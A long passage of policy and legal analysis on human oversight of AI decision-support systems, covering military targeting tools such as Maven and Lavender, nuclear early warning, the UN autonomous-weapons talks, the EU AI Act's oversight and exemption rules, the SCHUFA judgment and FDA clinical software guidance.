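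Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the checking to the other. The exercise showed that the template can reveal gaps on paper, but it didn't test whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

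### NATO's methods and the bowtie model

A NATO research group similarly views control as spread over many people and stages. Its 2025 report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes control in real time from control in advance, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. According to the trade publication Nordic Defence Sector, the group proposes 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. The group does not present any of them as a universal solution.

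The group uses a "holistic bowtie model" to show how the methods affect one another. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues also set out the model in a 2024 book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes it as linking human-machine systems, organisations and societies with larger systems such as Earth and space. A model this broad will fit almost any measure, so it is more useful for finding where a measure belongs than for choosing between two measures.

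The distinction between real-time and prior control is more immediately helpful. Boardman and McNeish, who build on the group's work, say supervision during use may be impossible because an enemy jams communications, a defensive weapon has to respond too fast, one person has too many systems to watch, or there is more information than anyone can process. The last of these is the usual reason for installing a filter. Control over what the officer sees then lies with the people who chose the training images, set the threshold, designed the screen and accepted the test results beforehand.

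Wood defends prior control, in which commanders limit where, when and against what a weapon operates, even for weapons that nobody can recall after launch. He argues that such a weapon extends the commanders' will. The same approach could protect an officer with a filtered view. A rule against striking any building without a recent image of every entrance works even when nobody suspects that a bus is there. But whoever writes the rules also needs accurate information. A commander who draws a no-strike zone around every school on the map will leave out a school that a system has labelled as a warehouse.

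### Is the concept too vague?

Kwik (2022) argues in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that a lack of clarity has limited the term's use in policy and lawmaking, and several governments have made the same complaint at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish list some alternatives, which combine words such as "appropriate", "sufficient" or "substantive" with "control", "judgment", "supervision" or "involvement". The UN group of experts has lately preferred "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some versions of the concept are "bans in disguise" because they implicitly require that nobody ever uses an autonomous system autonomously.

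Lawyers and engineers often use vague standards, such as "reasonable care", which has gained a more definite meaning case by case. Kwik responds to the vagueness of meaningful human control by breaking it into elements, including awareness. For the operator's view, testers can make the concept even more definite by measuring how often the decisive image reaches the officer and how often officers act on it when it does. They could then compare how much control different arrangements give the officer, even without agreement on the minimum.

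This answers only part of the complaint. None of the accounts gives a number for "sufficient" information, so a government that wants a legal threshold will still have to choose one. The sensible comparison for a filter is with what officers would notice without it, which is often far from everything. A filter that loses one decisive frame in 200 might still be better than an exhausted officer who goes through every frame alone.

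### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where operators took much of the blame for misreading the state of the plant, although an indicator light showed only the command sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position.

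Boardman and McNeish connect Elish's idea with "nominal human control", a phrase from the UN talks for people whom an organisation includes mainly to satisfy a policy and who have little or no real influence over the result. Defenders of meaningful human control can fairly reply that they introduced the concept to rule this out. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021) translate the theory of tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can build for, and they ask that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system.

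The case of the officer with the missing frame shows how hard this is to apply in practice. An inquiry after the strike would find that the officer had time, training and a working veto, all of which make the officer look more blameworthy even though none of them helped. The inquiry might conclude that the officer should have asked for more images, which would be fair if something on the screen had suggested a gap, or if officers were supposed to check the rejected images and this one neglected to. Otherwise, the people who set the threshold had more influence over the outcome than the officer did, particularly if they knew the filter's miss rate and told nobody.

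Sharing blame is risky because if 12 people each made a small decision about the filter, each can blame the other 11. Tracing is useful because it requires at least one person who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. A military could name that person before anyone uses the software.

### Two kinds of loop

Officials often promise that a human will stay "in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase confuses being kept informed with being part of a control loop. A colleague who keeps someone in the loop sends them information, usually without expecting them to act on it. In a control loop, such as that of a remotely operated robot, information travels from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the motors. Wilson and colleagues say that most AI systems used for decisions have no such return path. They compare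 loose use of the phrase to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe while leaving the person's role unspecified.

They also report a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI working together performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and there were gains in creative tasks. This is strong evidence against assuming that a person's presence makes a system safer, though an average over many tasks is a poor guide to a particular targeting cell or hospital.

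People can mistake information for control, as well as the reverse. An employee who gets a copy of every automated decision but can't change any has information without control. The officer, by contrast, has a command that reliably stops the strike but a view that leaves out the reason to use it. Wilson and colleagues describe automated monitoring as providing information only, "albeit curated information", and call it inherently passive. "Passive" is too mild a word for curation that decides which frames an officer sees. A promise to keep a person in the loop would mean more if it specified both what the person can change and which source data reaches them.

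### All perception is mediated

A mediated view does not by itself prevent control. If it did, nobody would ever have been in control of a battle, or of a car in fog. Commanders have always made decisions from incomplete views. Binoculars hide most of the landscape, maps start to go out of date on the day they are printed, and scouts report what seemed important to them. Even the naked eye takes in little detail away from the point a person is looking at.

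So mediation alone doesn't deprive the officer of control, and none of these accounts depends on the claim that it does. Their test is whether the person knows enough, which some kinds of mediation make much harder to judge than others. Someone using binoculars can see the edge of the picture and turn to look past it, whereas the officer sees no gap where the 200th frame should be. Binoculars also leave things out because of where those things are, but the filter left out the frame with the bus because a model had scored it as unimportant, and judging importance was supposed to be the officer's job.

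A scout is a closer comparison, because scouts also select what to report. On the Vincennes, crew members told the captain that a climbing airliner was descending. A captain misled by his crew has the same problem as an officer misled by software, so any requirement about the operator's view should apply to human staff as well.

Scouts and AI filters still differ, and some of the differences favour the filter. An officer can ask a scout what else was in the street and learn things the report left out. Different scouts also tend to miss different things, while a single model may choose the images for hundreds of strikes and miss the same kind of object in all of them. But testers can run a model on thousands of scenes with known contents, which is hardly possible with a scout. An officer who has seen good results from such a test may have better reason to trust the filter than to trust a sergeant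 whose error rate nobody has measured.

If that filter then drops the one frame showing the bus, it seems more accurate to call the strike a terrible accident than to say the officer was never in control. The same would be true if a reliable scout had looked away at the wrong moment. The case for saying the officer lacked control is stronger if nobody measured what the filter drops, or if the officer had no way to ask for what it dropped. The difficult cases fall in between, such as when an officer uses a filter over a city after it has done well on desert roads.

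## Targeting support in war and the talks on autonomous weapons

Software may have handled a target several times before an officer approves a strike on it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe targeting as a cycle in which staff designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets, and note that militaries could use decision-support systems at every step. They also warn that the word "support" assumes the software helps the person who decides.

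### From sensor to approval

A target might go through seven steps.

| Step | What the software may do | What the approving officer may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Selects frames, calls or messages | Items it ranked low |
| Identify | Labels an object, or gives a person a score | Other likely labels, or how close the score was to the threshold |
| Analyse | Links the target to other records, such as a phone to a building | A doubtful match |
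| Track | Estimates where the target is now | The age of the last observation |
| Vet | Checks no-strike lists and estimates how many civilians are nearby | Errors in the list, or people who arrived later |
| Match | Proposes a weapon and a time | The options it ranked lower |
| Approve | Displays the target's file | Whatever the earlier steps left out |

The software recommends an action only at the sixth step, but a mistake in any of the first five can make the approval wrong. Suppose each of those five steps is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody catches them. All five are then right in about 77% of files (0.95⁵). An officer who has heard that the software is 95% accurate would expect one file in 20 to contain an error, but more than one in five would.

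Real errors are often linked, which can make them harder to spot. If software mistakes a school for a warehouse, it will probably also underestimate the number of civilians inside. The officer then sees two entries that seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same error.

### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that outsiders often can't tell which technologies a system contains or what part it played in a particular strike. The public knows about the best-known systems only from a few official statements and journalists' sources.

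Officials have been fairly open about Maven. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on one day. She said that people checked what the software found, and that software for recommending attack plans or weapons had done worse than human planners in an exercise. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. The army has soldiers use Maven with its labels on the screen, and those figures don't show how well soldiers do with the labels.

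The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have acknowledged using Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 they said that it recommends targets to an analyst, and that the aim is for its recommendation to completely match the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said earlier that year that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system had produced 100 a day.

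Most of what the public has heard about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to these sources, the military began relying on the list after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time.

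The IDF replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that "information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

Both accounts involve a person in the decision, but they disagree about how much that person checked. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer's testimony and may not describe every unit. Approval logs would settle the disagreement. If the testimony is accurate, the check could hardly have caught the most important errors. An analyst who only confirms that a target is male will notice if the software has marked a woman, but not if it has marked a male civilian. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700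 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked.

General promises of human control, such as Admiral Cooper's, don't show what happened in a particular strike. An official finding would have to establish which images the officer received, how they were labeled, how long the officer spent on them and what was in the building.

### The case for less civilian harm

People also misidentify targets without AI. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a team had followed an aid worker's car for hours and mistaken him for a bomber. The US Air Force's inspector general attributed the error to confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the strike.

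A detector that marked the child might have stopped that strike. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the US analysis centre CNA, has proposed software that warns of civilians entering a target area, or of a likely mix-up between a target and something nearby. Unlike a detector that looks for targets, this software should be set to accept many false alarms, because failing to detect a civilian can lead to a death, while a false alarm usually only causes a delay.

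Faster analysis could also give officers more time for each target if commanders used the time that way, but Kochavi's figures suggest they did not. A rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold increase, so unless the number of reviewers grew at a similar rate, each target would get far less human attention. Testing the claim that software reduces civilian harm requires comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without it, under the same rules on how many deaths commanders will accept. A count of how many targets the software found correctly would not show whether harm fell.

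### An experiment with 9,000 people

Militaries usually respond to worries about automation bias by promising to train their officers. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested something close to this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in an image belonged to their own side or an enemy. They gave a first answer, and some then received a suggestion attributed to a human analyst or an AI system before giving a final answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

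People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge overestimate their competence. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the description of the adviser also affected whether participants changed their answers.

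A short course could therefore do harm if it moves officers from wariness to misplaced confidence. But the study compared people who already differed in what they knew, so it doesn't show what effect a course would have. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and trained officers might respond differently. They also could look at the aircraft before hearing the advice, unlike an officer who sees only a label.

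### Nuclear early warning

Leaders warned of a nuclear attack depend entirely on what sensors and staff report to them. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars pick up the missiles some minutes later, and staff combine the reports into an assessment. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, or much less if launched from a submarine near the coast. The president may have ten minutes or less to decide after receiving the assessment.

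Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it could relieve this pressure. If software cut the assessment from six minutes to one, the president would have five more minutes to consult advisers or wait for radar data. That would be a real benefit, because haste is dangerous. But if the assessment came from a model that combined thousands of signals, analysts might need hours to work out why it indicated an attack. In five minutes, they could only repeat the conclusion and perhaps give the president the model's confidence level.

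In past false alarms, people had other information to weigh against the warning. On 9 November 1979, American computers displayed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none had detected missiles. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles, with the highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. Software that merged satellite and radar data into one assessment could prevent officers from checking each source separately, and a long record of correct output could make them less likely to question a warning as Petrov did.

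Even with better software, most alarms would still be false. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given year is one in 1,000, and the system would detect any attack but raises one false alarm every ten years. About 1% of its alarms would be real. If AI cut false alarms to one every 100 years, this would rise to about 9%. But the staff on duty would probably never have seen a false alarm, so they might be much readier to believe one.

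In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes need not mean that they want machines to decide. The resolution goes further than that promise because it also covers the systems that support the decision.

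### What the law expects attackers to know

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how armed forces fight, largely judges attackers by what they knew or should have found out. The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions:

- *Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at military targets.
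- *Proportionality* forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated.
- *Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

What an attacker can expect, anticipate or verify depends on the information available. In its 2003 judgment in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, would have expected. A wrong label can therefore change the legal assessment of a strike even though the actual danger to civilians is the same. For example, if an officer reasonably believes that a school is an empty warehouse, the expected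 civilian harm is close to zero.

The officer may then have broken no rule, even though the children died. The inspector general similarly found mistakes in Kabul but no violation of the law of war. But an officer who could have opened the source data and didn't may have failed to do everything feasible. If commanders allowed only 20 seconds for each target, the failure may be partly theirs, because the duty of precaution also covers those who plan an attack. On this reading, the duty can extend to whoever chose the software and set its threshold, though lawyers disagree about how far back it goes.

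Under the Protocol, attackers must also presume that the enemy is not using a school or a house for military purposes if this is in doubt. The presumption protects people only if someone has a doubt. Software that displays only "warehouse", when it rates "school" almost as likely, hides the uncertainty that would have triggered the presumption. Showing the second most likely label as well would be a small change to the screen, but it could have large legal consequences.

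The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, though they accept some of its rules as customary law. The Protocol requires members to review the legality of new weapons, means or methods of warfare. States and lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that only provides information.

### What states want from the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on "a set of elements of an instrument", which might or might not become a treaty.

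The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An ordinary bus that has carried soldiers may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes, but a tank remains a military object whoever is using it. The limit would therefore reduce how much depends on the system's interpretation of the scene.

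Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said in September 2026 that existing law applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm. He called human control important but said that each state should choose what form it takes. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States also opposes binding rules. The US defence department's policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

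Many other states want a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states that support negotiations, including 70 CCW members, more than half the membership. Austria told the September meeting that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the remaining disputes. China asked only for a next step that everyone could accept.

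### From the December draft to the September text

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome "monumental", while Austria said it was well below its expectations and complained of last-minute deletions. The table compares the draft of 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with the later text as Human Rights Watch and in den Bosch describe it.

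| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, with details of how people exercise them |
| Law that their use must satisfy | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair; IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
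| Knowledge of the system | States ensure that its capabilities, limits and effects "are understood" | Its use and effects "can be understood" |
| Design and development | Covered, along with use | References removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Manufacture of systems that cannot comply with IHL | States refrain from it | Paragraph removed on 3 September |

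The chair and Human Rights Watch may disagree about the law because some human rights law also applies in armed conflict, and a text limited to international humanitarian law would leave it out. The reference to design and development matters more for what operators see, because engineers decide during design whether a screen shows one label or several. By the time an officer uses the system, it is usually too late to change this.

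The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" could weaken the text considerably. In den Bosch explained on 3 September, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that states would find it difficult to ensure understanding. That is true, but a system can be understandable even if none of its users understand it. For example, a manual that explains the filter's miss rate could satisfy the new wording without any officer having read it.

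According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also omitted references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The July draft had included all four, and the ICRC had asked states to keep them. Traceability would have been especially useful to an inquiry into what an operator saw.

States also disagree about what the agreed text means. According to United Nations records, Türkiye said on the last day that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct human control. It also said that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Another state could read the same words as creating a new duty and still be part of the consensus.

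### The Review Conference

The CCW's five-day Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but their effort fell short, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

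Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution approved in a UN General Assembly committee in October. The mandate commits states to drafting something, unlike earlier mandates for discussion. But under the consensus rule, any of the 128 members can still prevent the result from becoming binding.

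### Does the definition reach systems that only inform?

The December draft defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system like Lavender is outside this definition because it is software without a weapon and does not engage targets. Maven is also outside it when it draws a yellow box around a vehicle and a person decides what to do, even if that person approves every box within a second.

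A closer case is the 2020 exercise in which software found a tank, soldiers confirmed it and a message went to a rocket launcher. Before the September text was adopted, in den Bosch stated for the record that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. If the soldiers could switch off the confirmation step and the system would then find and fire at targets unaided, it would arguably be an autonomous weapon even while they were confirming each target. It would not be an autonomous weapon if a crew still had to fire the launcher.

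He also explained a phrase about a "specific group of targets" that the attackers "have themselves determined", such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon sent against such a group can fall outside the definition, whereas one that chooses its own targets within a broad category falls inside. The distinction is difficult to apply if software compiles a list of 40 vehicles, an officer approves it in a few minutes, and a drone then hunts them down without further orders. A state could argue that the drone is outside the definition because the officer determined the group, although the officer had only the software's labels to go by. Another state could reply that approving a list without checking it doesn't count as determining the group. In his explanation, the chair didn't specify how much the attackers must know about the targets.

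The December draft restored the word "identify" to the definition, which may widen this gap. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records concerns that the change would narrow the definition's scope. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to meet the definition, a military could leave identification to separate software and call it an information aid. The phrase "functionally integrated" might mean that the software and the weapon still count as one system, depending on how closely they have to be linked.

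The December draft included provisions for states to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", provide understandable interfaces and train operators in what the system can and can't do. These would suit a targeting database as well as a drone, but they apply only to systems within the definition. An officer would therefore have some protection against a misleading screen when approving an autonomous weapon's mission, but none when ordering an ordinary air strike from the same screen.

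Other forums have addressed military AI more broadly. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on AI in the military domain as a whole. Russia and the United States voted against. Under a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, military AI explicitly includes decision-support systems, and states should train the people who use it to make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, so for now an officer reading a targeting screen is bound mainly by humanitarian law.

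## Civil law on human oversight of systems that inform decisions

The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses the risk that people will rely too heavily on systems that only inform them. It would not help the officer at the targeting screen, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could help an applicant for sickness benefits whose case official reads an AI summary of the file, although such a summary may fall under an exemption for preparatory work.

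### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety-related AI systems in regulated products and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, policing and public benefits. *Article 14* (European Commission online edition) requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

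| Article 14 requirement | What it could mean for an official reading a summary |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know that summaries omit facts, and notice when one has |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a well-written summary can still be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "no heart disease" means that a doctor ruled it out or that the file doesn't mention it |
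| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Ignore the summary and read the file |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Switch the tool off |

The requirement on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. In the life-support experiment, many students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check it.

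In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias or regulate the risk directly. They also argue that the Act divides responsibility badly because it places the awareness duty on the provider, while the bias depends partly on workplace conditions the provider doesn't control, such as time pressure.

Article 14 doesn't expressly give overseers access to the source data. A lawyer could argue that the first requirement implies this access, since an official who sees only the summary can't notice what it omits. A provider could reply that access isn't "appropriate and proportionate" for a simple tool.

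The Article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces on camera. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work where it considers the check disproportionate.

Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and how the provider measured it, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The instructions must also explain the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

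The Article doesn't specify which errors an accuracy figure must count. The provider of a summary tool could truthfully report that 99% of the tool's sentences match the file, but that figure wouldn't measure omissions. The instructions also go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so the official depends on the agency to pass on what matters.

### When the duties begin

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. Systems that conform to these standards are presumed to comply, so the standards will largely determine what oversight means in practice. By October 2026, the standards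 bodies had published only one, on quality management.

Existing systems intended for public authorities will have longer to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give their deadline as 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Under *Article 6(3)*, a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must meet at least one of four conditions:

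- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever conditions it meets.

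Suppose the official uses software to summarise medical reports before deciding whether to grant sickness benefits. Evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits is one of the uses in Annex III, and the European Commission states in its draft guidelines that human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within the Annex. The provider therefore needs the exemption even though the official makes the decision, and small differences in what the tool does can determine whether it qualifies.

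| What the tool does | Likely result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Summarises medical reports that the official must also review | Exempt |
| Summarises an interview that the official attended and can check it against | Exempt |
| Answers a factual question, such as the applicant's age | Exempt, if the official must review the information |
| Answers legal questions about this applicant's eligibility | High-risk |
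| Flags possible fraud for a person to investigate | High-risk |
| Predicts whether the applicant will depend on benefits for a long time | High-risk |

The Act therefore covers some tools that leave the decision to a person. A tool that flags possible fraud is high-risk because its flags can delay a payment or lead to a refusal, even if an official investigates every one. The Commission would also treat linked tools as one system if their joint output materially influences individual decisions, so a provider couldn't avoid the rules by having an exempt summary tool feed a separate tool that recommends refusals.

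The Commission's treatment of summaries is harder to defend. In an example about visa files, it allows software to sort documents into fixed folders, but not to hide them or label them "useful" or "less useful". Yet a program that reduces 100 pages to one effectively treats every paragraph it leaves out as less useful. The choice of facts can point the official towards opposite decisions, as with the two accurate summaries of one log.

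The Commission says the official must review "the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. But reading all 100 pages would cancel the time saved, and an official who uses the summary to judge which pages are relevant will probably miss what it omitted.

Articles 13 and 14 also do not apply to an exempt tool. The exemption relies on a careful human check but removes the duties that were meant to make that check possible. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database. The authorities can reclassify the tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

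Some exemption is reasonable. The full duties would be expensive for a tool that only translates applications or removes duplicates, and an overworked official may make fewer mistakes with a summary than without one. The Commission also wants the conditions interpreted narrowly, and warns that a provider can't obtain the exemption just by adding a requirement for human involvement. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

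Agencies could test for material influence instead of inferring it from a tool's description. They could prepare two equally accurate summaries of each file that include different facts, and randomly assign which one an official sees. If officials granted benefits in 60% of cases with one set of summaries and 35% with the other, the summaries would be influencing the outcome, regardless of what officials were instructed to read.

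### When a summary becomes profiling

Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A tool that summarises medical reports processes personal data automatically, so its processing counts as profiling if it evaluates the applicant.

Reporting that the applicant had a back operation in March would not normally count. If the software itself concluded that the applicant was unlikely to return to work, it would be predicting their health and employment, and the exemption would no longer apply. The European Commission gives the example of software that combines signs such as a person's age and missing documents into a score for their risk of being trafficked.

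A harder case is a summary that repeats a doctor's opinion that the applicant exaggerates pain. The doctor made the evaluation, but the software put it on the first page. A tool could also start profiling after an update, for instance if the provider added a line rating how consistent the applicant's statements were. An agency that checked the tool only at purchase would miss the change.

### The SCHUFA judgment

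SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to disclose its data on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it was calculated, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

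The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a score is itself such a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

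The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but the rules on automated decisions would not have required it to explain the score to her. An applicant who is refused benefits because of a bad summary could face a similar gap, since the official may not know what the software left out.

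The judgment doesn't establish that a summary is a decision. A lender can apply a cut-off to a score, whereas an official still has to apply the benefit rules to the facts in a summary. But if officials decided nearly every case from the summary alone, a court might be persuaded that the summary is comparable to a score.

### The US exemption for clinical software

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency currently interprets this exclusion.

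Software must meet four conditions to qualify. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. This condition is closer to what an operator needs than Article 6(3)'s focus on influence. A doctor who can see that the software recommended a drug because of a kidney test can look up the test. But the basis includes only what the software used, so reviewing it may not reveal an allergy that the software overlooked.

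Another condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), excludes software that analyses medical images. A program that marks possible tumours on a mammogram can't qualify, even though the radiologist can see the whole image, while a program that turns 200 pages of notes into a recommendation might qualify even if the doctor has no time to open them. The difference makes some sense, because a radiologist can't learn why the program marked one part of an image just by seeing the image.

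The 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington, critics accused the earlier version of adding conditions that weren't in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. They also note that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

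| Rule | What it asks | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3) | Does the system materially influence decisions? | The provider's account of the intended purpose | If not, the high-risk duties don't apply |
| SCHUFA | Do others draw strongly on the output? | What lenders do with it | If so, the score counts as an automated decision |
| US clinical software | Can the clinician independently review the basis? | The intended purpose and what the software shows | If so, and it meets the other conditions, it is not a medical device |

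Of the three tests, the SCHUFA test depends most on how people actually behave, but the evidence may become available only after lenders have refused many people. The other two can apply before anyone uses the system, but a provider can describe readers as more careful than they really are.

### Aviation rules

Aviation regulators already treat false information as a hazard in itself. Under the certification rules for large aircraft, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, about one in a billion per flight hour. Official guidance lists misleading attitude information on both pilots' main displays among these failures. Pilots in cloud who follow a false horizon may fly into the ground even though they still control the aircraft.

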